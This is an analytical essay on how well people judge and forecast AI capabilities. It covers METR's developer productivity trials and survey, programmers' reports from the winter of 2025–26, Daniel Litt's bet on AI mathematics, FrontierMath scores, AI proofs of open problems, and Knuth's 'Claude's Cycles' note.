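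When participants were almost sure that someone was under 21 but the AI classified the person as over 21, their average estimate of the probability that the person was over 21 rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they leaned only slightly against the AI's answer, they moved about eight points. Under Bayes' rule, the less certain participants should have moved much more than the nearly certain ones. The AI classified as over 21 about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of about 2.75. If that advice was independent of what participants had seen in the photograph, someone at 2.5% should have moved only to about 7%, and someone at 45% should have moved to 69%. Telling half of the participants these accuracy rates made little difference.

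One possible reason is that people who said 2.5% were never that certain, and the disagreement made them reconsider. Either way, someone who had almost ruled something out can change their mind a lot after seeing fairly weak evidence, so forecasters shouldn't assume that a sceptic's large change of mind reflects strong evidence.

Kovach and colleagues also tested whether participants responded less to the AI's advice after it appeared to make an obvious mistake, for instance by contradicting an answer that a participant was very sure of and didn't revise. They seemed to respond less on the next photograph, but the association was close to zero once the researchers added controls. This is weak evidence on how people react to errors, because participants never learned which recommendations were wrong. Dewey's mistakes, by contrast, were obvious and clearly reduced trust.

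### Experts and future systems

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, paid for sessions of five to about 45 minutes. Experts might generalise better, but the available evidence gives little reason to assume so. Radiologists are the best-studied experts. Agarwal and colleagues measured how radiologists combined their own reading of X-rays with an AI system's and, according to Kovach and colleagues, found that the radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight. Kovach and colleagues examined the same data and found signs that radiologists, too, reacted most when fairly confident advice contradicted something they were sure of.

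Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave trained management consultants access to GPT-4. Dreyfuss and Raux report that this made the consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within the model's abilities. Dell'Acqua's team called the uneven boundary of those abilities the "jagged technological frontier". Like the radiologists, the consultants knew their own work well but still misjudged where the AI would fail.

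Familiarity with AI may not help much either. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that it would choose what they would have chosen themselves. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices better. But an AI system's preferences may be harder to learn from ordinary use than whether its programs run or its proofs are correct.

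The systems in these experiments are also far behind those of late 2026. Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 and older or smaller models, Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5 in the laboratory, and Kovach and colleagues used an age-estimation model described in 2018. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people reason than about how uneven the newest systems' abilities are. People who keep assuming that tasks hard for humans are hard for AI will make smaller mistakes if AI's strengths and weaknesses become more human-like, and larger ones if AI improves fastest at things people find hard.

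None of these researchers asked anyone to forecast a future system, which also requires judging how it will differ from the current one. Someone who knew GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses perfectly would still have had to guess which weaknesses its successor would lack. Its trouble with Hofstadter's nonsense questions, for example, was gone from the successor.

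## Programmers and the gap between felt and measured gains, 2025 to 2026

Programmers use AI on their own work for weeks or months, so their impressions might be more reliable than those of people in short experiments. In early 2025, METR tested such impressions by timing developers and asking them how much AI had helped. METR knows of no other study that has compared measured and perceived effects in the same people.

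### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

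The developers defined the tasks before randomization, which made the trial stricter than earlier ones. Other researchers had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

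where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The forecast stands in for the difficulty of the task, and exp(β) − 1 is the percentage change in time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The adjustment for difficulty made a difference. The raw averages were 34% apart, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

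Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they thought it had taken about 80. The outside experts METR asked were further off, with the 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and the 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

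The developers reported their own times, and screen recordings gave nearly the same result. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' figures. The developers also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. So they knew how long they had worked but misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they had no chance to observe.

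The recordings also showed that developers sometimes didn't use AI when it was allowed, and used it in 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it wasn't. Both would make the difference between the groups look smaller, but neither would turn a speed-up into a slowdown.

### Why it felt faster

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it, or doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a task with AI, then threw the result away and did the task by hand.

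The developers may have judged their speed by how hard the work felt. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. If effort explains the gap, the developers noticed a real benefit and mistook it for speed. Becker and colleagues list this among the explanations for which their evidence is unclear.

They are more confident that optimism itself contributed to the slowdown. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so anyone who knew it was slowing them down, and cared only about speed, would have stopped using it.

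One participant, Domenic Denicola, published his own account on domenic.me. He maintains jsdom, a partial web browser written in JavaScript, and completed 19 tasks for the trial over about a month of weekends. He concluded that AI had been "a drag on velocity, while subjectively feeling like a speedup". On repetitive jobs, such as writing dozens of similar tests, he made a game of getting the agent to do everything, which was more fun than typing, but he doesn't think it was faster.

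Denicola wondered whether METR had been unlucky with him. He had forecast 30 minutes for one task with AI that took more than four hours, though it might have taken even longer by hand. But he had also misjudged tasks without AI, in both directions, and he decided to trust the average across all the developers more than his own sense of what would have happened.

Another participant, Philipp Burckhardt, conceded that AI may have "even hampered my efforts", Fortune reported. Quentin Anthony, one of four participants who worked faster with AI, cut his time by 38%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He blamed the general slowdown on developers who treat AI as a "magic bullet". His 38% figure is hard to interpret because, with about 15 tasks per developer, some developers would probably look faster by luck.

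The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that AI tools have a learning curve, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The trial gives this objection little support. Developers with and without Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts, and the slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use. For developers with more than 50 hours of experience, the estimated change in speed was about zero. An earlier estimate, based on the only developer then known to have passed 50 hours, was a speedup of about 25%. It fell after a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had started with more than 100 hours.

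The result does not show that AI slowed programmers in general, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. Their developers already knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The trial is better evidence about self-assessment. Sixteen skilled people used a tool for many hours on familiar work and, on average, thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

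### The winter of 2025–26

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that AI agents were about ten years from being able to work like an employee or an intern. For now, he said, "they just don't work." He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a simple version of ChatGPT, and had found coding agents "not net useful" for it. For example, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the models kept suggesting the standard one instead. He preferred autocomplete, in which the model finishes code the programmer has begun.

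By January Karpathy had changed how he worked. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In a February post that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, his example was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes, which he said would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

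Part of the contrast comes from comparing different claims. In October Karpathy was judging whether an agent could replace an intern, and in January whether it could write code while he supervised. He had also told Patel that he used agents every day, found them "extremely impressive", and relied on them for routine code and for Rust, a programming language he was still learning. In January he still advised people to "watch them like a hawk", because they made subtle conceptual errors and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. His opinion of coding agents rose, but he did not withdraw his forecast about employees, which has not yet resolved.

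Many other programmers described that winter similarly, and Willison collected their accounts on his blog. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "an order of magnitude better" than coding models released months before. Paul Ford, who used to run a software company, wrote in The New York Times that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had "suddenly got much better" in November. *November Inflection* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, is by someone who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, and didn't realise it at the time.

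Willison's posts are especially useful because they have dates. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and that day he published "Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult", in which he announced no turning point. Six weeks later, on 4 January, he wrote that the November models had tipped "across an invisible capability line". He has since explained that many people spent the December holidays trying out the new tools, which may be why Karpathy dates the change to December and Ford to November.

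Benchmark results from the time were mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, OpenAI's new GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 77.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Codex-Max led by much more, 58.1% to 42.8%. The longest time horizon METR had measured more than doubled between August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and January 2026. These figures show fast progress, but none shows a tenfold jump in a few months.

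### How a small improvement can feel sudden

In the September talk *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) called the November models "incremental improvements" that nevertheless turned coding agents from tools that often made mistakes into ones reliable enough for daily use. Simple arithmetic shows how an incremental improvement can have this effect.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Giving it to an agent takes 20 minutes of your time, for writing instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, you need another 20 minutes to undo the damage and then the full hour to do the work yourself. If p is the agent's chance of success, the expected time in minutes is

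20 + 80 × (1 − p)

At a success rate of 45%, using the agent takes an average of 64 minutes per task, compared with 60 by hand, so it makes sense to do the work by hand. At 55% the average falls to 56 minutes, and it makes sense to give the agent every task of this kind. An improvement of ten percentage points can therefore reverse how someone works while saving them only four minutes per task. Karpathy's switch from 80% manual work to 80% agent work is good evidence that agents had become worth using for him, but weak evidence of how much time they saved.

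If the same reasoning is right, people will report a series of turning points as steady progress carries one kind of task after another across the line. Willison's later account fits this. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) counts three by November 2026. The first was the arrival of the coding agents. The second was Claude Fable 5, in June and July, which was the first model he could give a goal and some tools and expect to keep going until it had solved the problem. The third came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and at designing games. He hadn't decided whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth. Three or four turning points in a year look more like a fast trend than a series of separate jumps, though separate jumps are still possible.

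Willison's belief about AI game design was also already out of date when he stated it in public. Fable 5 had built him a dull game in August, and in a talk on 25 September he reassured the audience that designing a game people enjoy was still a human skill. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 three days earlier. When he later told Opus 5.5 to make one of his games "a LOT more fun", it spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing, and he found the result deeply entertaining. His belief had been a fair summary of the models he had tried.

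### Shumer's essay and its critics

Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, brought the programmers' message to a much larger audience with his essay *Something Big Is Happening*, posted on 9 February 2026. According to Wikipedia, it reportedly received more than 80 million views. The essay opens by recalling February 2020, when few people were paying attention to a virus spreading overseas. Shumer wrote that he was "no longer needed for the actual technical work" of his job, and that one new model had something that felt "like judgment. Like taste."

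Shumer's critics mostly attacked the conclusions he drew. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the rest of the essay irresponsible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called it "weaponized hype" and complained that Shumer gave no data on reliability. This objection is fair, because a person can describe their own job accurately without knowing how often the same tools fail for others.

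Shumer's record is another reason to give his enthusiasm less weight. In 2024 he promoted Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model, but independent researchers could not reproduce its results. He apologised and said he had got ahead of himself, according to om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026). But Woolf and Karpathy, who had both been sceptical, also said that coding agents had recently become much better, so that claim does not depend on Shumer.

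### The follow-up that lost its most enthusiastic users

METR had started a second experiment in August 2025, before the mood changed that winter. Fifty-seven developers took part, ten of them from the first trial, and they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories (METR, 2026). The design was nearly the same, but METR paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
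|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero. METR writes the middle result as a speedup of "-18%", which is easy to misread. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, although it had changed sign.

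The change between the trials is better supported than either follow-up figure. The estimates for the first trial and the returning developers differ by about 2.3 standard errors, calculated from the published intervals. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. This rough calculation assumes that the two estimates are independent and that the developers and tasks are comparable. METR gives good reasons to doubt that the developers and tasks are comparable.

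Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. One member of the original group was torn about returning, saying "I really like using AI!" Another developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In 2025, a participant in the first trial had already said he was unlikely to join another one for the same reason.

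Between 30% and 50% of the people who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because he might be randomly assigned to do them without AI.

Withholding a few tasks from a study can greatly lower the measured gain. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take two hours each, which AI shortens by 5%, and two large tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours each to two. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66%. If the developer withholds the two large ones, the total goes from 16 hours to 15.2, and METR would measure a gain of 5%. Its data would omit the tasks most likely to lead to an enthusiastic blog post. Public accounts have the opposite problem, since people rarely write about saving six minutes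 on a bug fix.

Other problems also made the results harder to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Some ran an agent in the background while working on something else, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken. METR also thinks the lower pay drove some people away.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It thinks its estimates are likely lower bounds on the speedup. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers knew which tasks AI would speed up most. The first trial had shown that developers could expect AI to speed them up a lot when it slowed them down, and that most of them kept using the tool afterward. Developers who refuse to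 work without AI clearly value it, but that may be because it saves time, makes the work more pleasant, or both.

METR is considering several new designs, including shorter experiments, higher pay, and tasks chosen by METR. It could also assign each developer to use AI either for every task or for none. That would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

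### Speed and value

Because trials had become so difficult, METR also tried asking people more carefully. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked about speed, meaning how much longer their work would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work they produced because of it. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording.

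The two can differ because people take on new tasks once those tasks become cheap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI has no effect on the other 36 hours, the speed gain for the week is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

The academic can truthfully report working almost four times as fast, even if the website hardly matters. The two 20-hour tasks in the earlier example raise the same issue, because the developer might never have done them without AI.

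Ford's account has a similar gap between price and value. He estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 to convert a large data set he cleaned up for a friend, and that rebuilding his own website would have cost him $25,000. These prices are a reasonable guide to what the labour used to cost, but he did the work for fun and might not have paid $25,000 for a new website. Karpathy, too, said that the main effect for him was doing more things, not working faster.

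Denicola returned to jsdom with Claude Code in the winter after the trial, and later wrote about it on domenic.me. He spent about three weeks replacing the part of the program that loads files, and found the work "addictive". He agreed that the latest models were "a step change" and that agents were now "probably a speedup". But the work closed only five difficult issues, one of which had been open since 2016 and had six votes from users. He also doubted that jsdom was a valuable project at all. He worried that a less disciplined team would use AI to clear its backlog of minor bugs and still ship on the original date.

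The survey contains some evidence that even the value figures are too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, which would make their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to benefit.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who had reported a value gain of at least 10x on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because what they described did not fit its sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge. None of the seven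 cases clearly supported a tenfold gain in value, though seven are too few to establish an error rate and METR relied partly on its own impressions.

Answers near the middle of the distribution are harder to check. Looking back a year later, participants put their value gain for March 2025 at 1.3x. Developers in the first trial gave a similar estimate at the time, a 20% cut in time, which amounts to working 1.25 times as fast, but the recorded times showed that they were slower. They had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80). If the survey's answers were too high by the same factor, the median speed gain would be 2x instead of 3x, and the value gain would be between 0.9x and 1.3x. Nobody knows whether the error stayed the same as the tools improved, so a survey alone can establish little about the size of the gains.

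The sample was not representative either. METR recruited through GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond.

### Newer measurements from company data

Data that software companies collect automatically avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to volunteer or guess. *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, describes figures on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering records. As of May 2026, the gains for individual developers had persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

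An enthusiastic programmer can easily miss this extra work, because it often falls to the colleague who reviews the code or repairs the system later. An earlier comparison also suggested this. In 2025, most respondents to DORA, a large survey of software teams, felt AI had made them more productive, while Faros's records showed steep increases in review time.

These growth rates don't show that AI made teams worse off overall, because when incidents are rare, the value of the extra output can outweigh the harm even if incidents double. Faros's data are also observational, so other changes at the same companies may have contributed. Anthropic's internal research found a large self-assessed gain and a rise in the number of code changes each engineer completed per day, but the second figure measures volume, which AI can raise without making the work more valuable.

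### Direction, timing and size

The winter's reports were probably right about the direction of change. The returning developers' results moved the same way, and so did METR's time horizons, which soon led Ajeya Cotra to revise her forecast upwards. The reported dates of the change, November or December 2025, also match the release of the new models, although many of the programmers had read each other's posts. Willison published a record of code contributions by Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, which were scattered through the summer and autumn and then rose sharply from December to February. This record is weak evidence about programmers in general, because Lütke is one executive whom Willison chose, but it does not depend on anyone's memory.

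The reports were much less reliable about the size of the gains. The benchmarks from that winter don't support Woolf's "order of magnitude", and the estimates in METR's follow-up range from a large gain to a small loss. A forecaster who read these accounts in January 2026 had good reason to expect more programmers to hand their work to agents, but not to expect software companies to produce three or ten times as much value.

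Programmers can judge the direction and timing of a change in AI capability better than its size. They have used both the old model and the new one, so they can notice that the new one needs fewer corrections. But to say how much faster AI makes them, they have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it, which gets harder as they stop coding by hand. Karpathy noticed in January that his ability to write code by hand was slowly fading. A programmer who has lost that skill would measure a larger gain from AI even if the AI had not improved.

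## Mathematicians who changed their minds, 2025 to 2026

Mathematicians' changes of mind should be better evidence than those of programmers. Programmers had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, whereas mathematicians who see a model settle a famous open problem already know that people tried for years and failed, and they can check the proof. One mathematician had also bet money on his opinion beforehand and set a date for it.

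### Litt's bet

Daniel Litt works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto. In March 2025 he posted a thread mocking inflated predictions about AI, and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu responded with a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. At those stakes, Litt would break even if his chance of losing was 25%.

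Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. By March 2030, AI had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. It had to do original research more than once, without mathematical guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt was the judge, and he added that a single feat such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, should count too.

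That July, AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted, Litt said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He expected poor long-term planning and a lack of training data to hold models back, though he allowed that researchers might soon solve these problems.

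Litt discussed the bet again on a podcast from Epoch AI, which the newsletter writer Alberto dates to January 2026. He said that the hardest problems AI could solve were still about as hard as contest problems. Whenever he thought about an open problem he asked models for ideas, and he had perhaps never received a good one for a deep problem. He gave conflicting answers about the bet, saying first that he had probably moved further towards his own side and then that 25% felt a little low. He described the basis of his forecasts as "primarily vibes". He also predicted that AI by itself would solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems within ten years, and that people and AI together would solve at most one. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize, and six were then open.

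By February, Daniel Litt expected to lose the bet, as he wrote in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. No single output seems to have changed his mind. Litt wrote that he had updated slowly over the past year, but that he had not been "correctly calibrated as to the capabilities of existing models". He said this showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

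Early that year, a group of mathematicians had also run a test called First Proof. They chose ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own unreleased papers, so no model could have seen the proofs in training, and gave AI companies a week to prove them. The test was closer to research than an Olympiad is. OpenAI's model appeared to prove five of the lemmas and Google DeepMind's about six. Litt told Scientific American that this was more than he had expected (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

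Litt's February revision didn't require extraordinary evidence, since a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough to move someone from 25% to 50%. By his own account, some of what he had missed was about models that already existed, so he could have learned it sooner.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had produced ten results on long-standing problems. Litt conceded the bet within days. The *Annals* had not accepted any AI-generated paper, but he expected models to meet the bet's terms very soon.

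He told Be Giant that he had made two mistakes. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He had also expected slower progress. Models already knew more than any mathematician but didn't do very good research, as a person with that knowledge almost certainly would, so he concluded that they lacked other skills. They then acquired some of those skills more easily than he expected, and their knowledge made up for the lack of others.

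Both mistakes come from expecting AI to find the same things easy and hard as people do, as the participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments did. Litt warned in July 2025 against reading too much into the Olympiad results, but the same habit of comparing models with people later made him too pessimistic.

### FrontierMath scores

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath contains difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of about 50 research-level problems.

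| Date | Model | Best Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (corrected version) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% (corrected version) |

The launch score comes from henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports that Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. The next two scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

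Part of the jump between March and June came from corrections to the benchmark. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and that all scores rose when Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Correct answers had been marked wrong where the official answer was wrong, so the earlier scores understated what models could do.

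OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to explain its models' scores, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those Epoch had held back.

Forecasters underestimated how fast the scores would rise. In May, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. Some of that error may come from not foreseeing the correction to the benchmark.

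Litt revised his view in February, at about the same time as the measured change, between the scores of 13% and 38%. He conceded once the change had happened, two months after Fable 5 reached 88%, but still before the event he had bet on.

Litt had also had a chance to use the trend, because during the podcast one of Epoch's researchers extrapolated the scores and expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of the following year. Litt replied that this was not relevant to whether models could search for interesting new examples in algebraic geometry, because the same question tests different things in people and in models. Someone who doesn't know a useful intermediate result needs a lot of reasoning to work out that it might exist and then prove it, while a model that has memorised the literature only has to recall it. Epoch's data gave this some support. Its raters had scored each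 problem for the background knowledge, execution and creativity it required, and models did worse on problems that required more background or longer execution, but the creativity required made no difference.

In the months after Litt made his argument, the benchmark scores and the number of solved research problems rose together. His argument was plausible, and he may have been right that the test mostly measured knowledge. The benchmark was still useful for forecasting, because knowledge turned out to matter more in research than he thought.

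### Open problems solved in 2026

Four months after the podcast, Litt's comparison with contest problems was out of date. Alberto recounts that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour. During the World Cup final that month, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the counterexample by the next morning.

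In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The solution shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but the case without a force remains open. Aaronson notes that the work relied on a method that two human mathematicians had pioneered. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that the Lean community has confirmed it.

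Litt's ten-year forecast about the Millennium problems therefore failed in less than a year. He could still argue that the solutions were not autonomous because people helped too much, but he had also expected at most one of the problems to be solved by anyone. If he had not already conceded his bet with Besiroglu, the Riemann proof might have settled it under the exception he had suggested himself.

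A list of famous successes could mislead, since nobody keeps a list of famous failures. It would be fairer to choose the problems first, perhaps by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, and then count how many AI had solved. OpenAI's October release comes closer to this, with full or partial solutions to about 9% of the problems it posed, though OpenAI chose those problems. The objection also applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

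AI proved the cycle double cover conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, which counts against another suspicion, that it mainly disproves conjectures. A disproof can take only one counterexample. AI also disproved the Erdős and Jacobian conjectures, and Alberto lists two more disproofs from late July.

These results support the astonished mathematicians more strongly than the benchmarks supported the programmers. Mathematicians who said in August or October that something extraordinary was happening were right, because by late November AI had solved the most famous open problem in their field.

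### Knuth's note

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had judged a language model once before, in April 2023, when he had 20 of his questions put to ChatGPT and published the answers with comments. He remarked that its confident tone made invented facts believable, and decided to leave such research to others.

Knuth (2026) opens *Claude's Cycles*, a note dated 28 February, with "Shock! Shock!" He reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks.

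The problem concerns a cube of m × m × m points, each with coordinates i, j and k between 0 and m − 1. Three one-way streets leave every point, each adding 1 to a different coordinate, and a coordinate that goes past m − 1 returns to 0. The task is to divide all the streets among three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had done this for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but they wanted a rule that works for every m.

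Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words and told it to record its progress after each program it ran. Simple formulas failed, and random searches solved small cubes without revealing a pattern. Then Claude looked again at one of the solutions it had found earlier and noticed that each choice depended on very little information. After 31 explorations and about an hour, it had a rule for odd m. If s is the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, one of the three trips goes as follows:

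- when s = 0, raise i if j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k
- when s = m − 1, raise k if i = 0, and otherwise raise j
- for any other s, raise k if i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j

With m = 3, a trip starting at 022 goes to 002, then 000, 001 and 011, and returns to 022 after visiting all 27 points.

Claude had tested the rule for five sizes and Stappers tested it for every odd m up to 101, but Knuth proved it. Part of his proof shows why odd numbers matter. While i is 0, k increases by 2 between consecutive visits to points with s = 0. If m is 5, steps of 2 take k from 0 to 2, 4, 1 and 3, which covers every value, but if m is 6, k returns to 0 after 2 and 4 and misses half the values. By 4 March, Kim Morrison had checked Knuth's proof in Lean.

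Knuth then calculated that 760 rules of this general type work for all odd m. Claude therefore needed a good way to describe the choices more than it needed to find one rare solution. It failed on even m, where Stappers reported that it got stuck and eventually couldn't write and run its search programs correctly. Within a week of the note, Ho Boon Suan obtained a construction for even m from GPT-5.3-codex and a 14-page proof of it from GPT-5.4 Pro.

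Knuth's two tests don't measure how much AI improved between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, he asked 20 varied questions and published every answer. In 2026, a friend coached Claude through one problem, restarted it when it broke down, and wrote to Knuth because it had worked. The products also differed, since Claude could write and run its own programs. But a confident tone can't explain the 2026 result, because Knuth has proved that the rule works.

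Knuth's surprise reflected nearly three years of progress at once. It came after FrontierMath scores had been rising for more than a year, but before AI had solved any of the year's famous problems. Litt had already predicted that AI would soon solve "mildly interesting" conjectures, by which he meant ones that somebody had stated in print and spent at least a few hours on. Knuth's problem fits that description. Knuth was also unclear about what he now believes. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days", which doesn't give a forecaster a probability.

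### A problem of one's own

Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, also reacted to the ten August results. He had spent about two years of graduate school on games for two players who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. If the players sometimes lose one game, their chance of winning many copies played at once should shrink as the number of copies grows. Yuen proved in 2016 that it does, and Astra proved that it shrinks exponentially, which Yuen had left open. An earlier model was also tested on this problem.

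Mowshowitz quotes Yuen's response at length in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Earlier AI results had impressed Yuen, but this one affected him more personally because he had cared about the question for years. His response fits Aaronson's 2023 prediction that people would change their minds one at a time, each over a task of their own.

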